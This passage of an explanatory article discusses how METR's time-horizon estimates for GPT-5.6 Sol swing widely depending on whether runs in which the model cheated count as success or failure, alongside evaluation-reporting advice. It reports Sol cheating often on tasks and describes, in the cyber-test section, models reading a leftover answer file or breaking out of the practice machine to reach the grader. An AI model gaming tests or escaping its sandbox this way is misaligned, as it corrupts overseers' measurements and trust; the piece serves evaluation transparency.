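The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although the model and its runs are the same. A model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. If so, discarding the attempts in which it cheated removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

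METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for measuring legitimate work, but the resulting figure could still be wrong. It could be too low if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it was marked as failing, and too high if METR missed any cheating and counted it as success. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the scaffold. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

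GPT-5.4 had shown a smaller version of the problem. Its estimated horizon was about 13 hours if cheating counted as success and about 6 hours if it counted as failure.

An ordinary pass rate is less sensitive to the rule. Suppose Model A found ten of its 62 flags in a file that the developer's staff had left on the practice machines by mistake. Its score would be 62% if those runs counted as successes, 58% if the developer discarded them, and 52% if they counted as failures. These differences are much smaller than Sol's, but discarding the runs or counting them as failures would still put A below the 60% threshold.

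Cyber tests also make cheating harder to define, because finding an unintended way into a system is part of the skill the developer wants to measure. Reading a forgotten answer file shows little about a model's ability to carry out real attacks, but breaking out of the practice machine to reach the grading program might show a great deal. A developer should describe such cases in its report even if it marks them as failures.

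### When the ruler changes

METR also changed the measure itself in January 2026, when it remeasured models with a new version of its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. AIGazine described an earlier chart that put GPT-5's horizon at between 2 and 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.5's at just over 4. Under the new version, GPT-5's horizon was about 3.6 hours and Opus 4.5's about 5.3, or 1.5 times as long. Someone who compared Opus 4.5's new figure with GPT-5's old one would get a ratio of about two, and would mistake part of the change in the test for progress in AI.

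In March METR fixed a problem in how it modelled the results, and the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, a drop of 17%, which is consistent with that correction. The drop is small compared with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, but the modelling problem was a systematic error, so it affected many models at once and no interval would have accounted for it. Because METR disclosed the change, readers can check which version a figure comes from before they use it in a trend.

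### What a reader can conclude about Sol

Based on METR's disclosures, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on software tasks is probably between 5 and 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and the estimate depends heavily on this rule. Readers can't tell with any confidence whether Sol is better or worse than Mythos Preview, because the two models' intervals cover much of the same range. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published by Transformer, nevertheless calls Sol's 11.3-hour estimate "less impressive than Claude Mythos". Results for each task would allow a paired comparison, which might show which model is better.

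METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. The scores and the trend both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because METR disclosed this evidence, readers who doubt the conclusion know what to question.

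A headline of "11 hours" alone would have made Sol look slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, while "270 hours" alone would have made it look about 17 times as capable at long tasks. In either case, readers would not have learned that Sol often broke the rules, which is important safety information.

### The invented result in two sentences

The hypothetical developer could replace its announcement with this:

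> We ran each model once on each of 100 practice break-ins in our first scaffold. Model A solved 62% (95% interval 52% to 72%) and Model B solved 55% (45% to 65%). We cannot conclude from these results that either model is below our 60% threshold, or that A is better than B (A's lead is 7 points, with an interval of −2 to 16). In a second scaffold with the same budget, A solved 70% and B solved 73%, so we are treating both models as over the threshold. However, each task covers only one step of an attack, and we do not know how often either model could break into a real company's network.

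The developer should publish the token limit, the grading rule, the number of crashes and any discarded runs in a table underneath. The new wording is longer and less flattering, and it reverses the original message about Model B.
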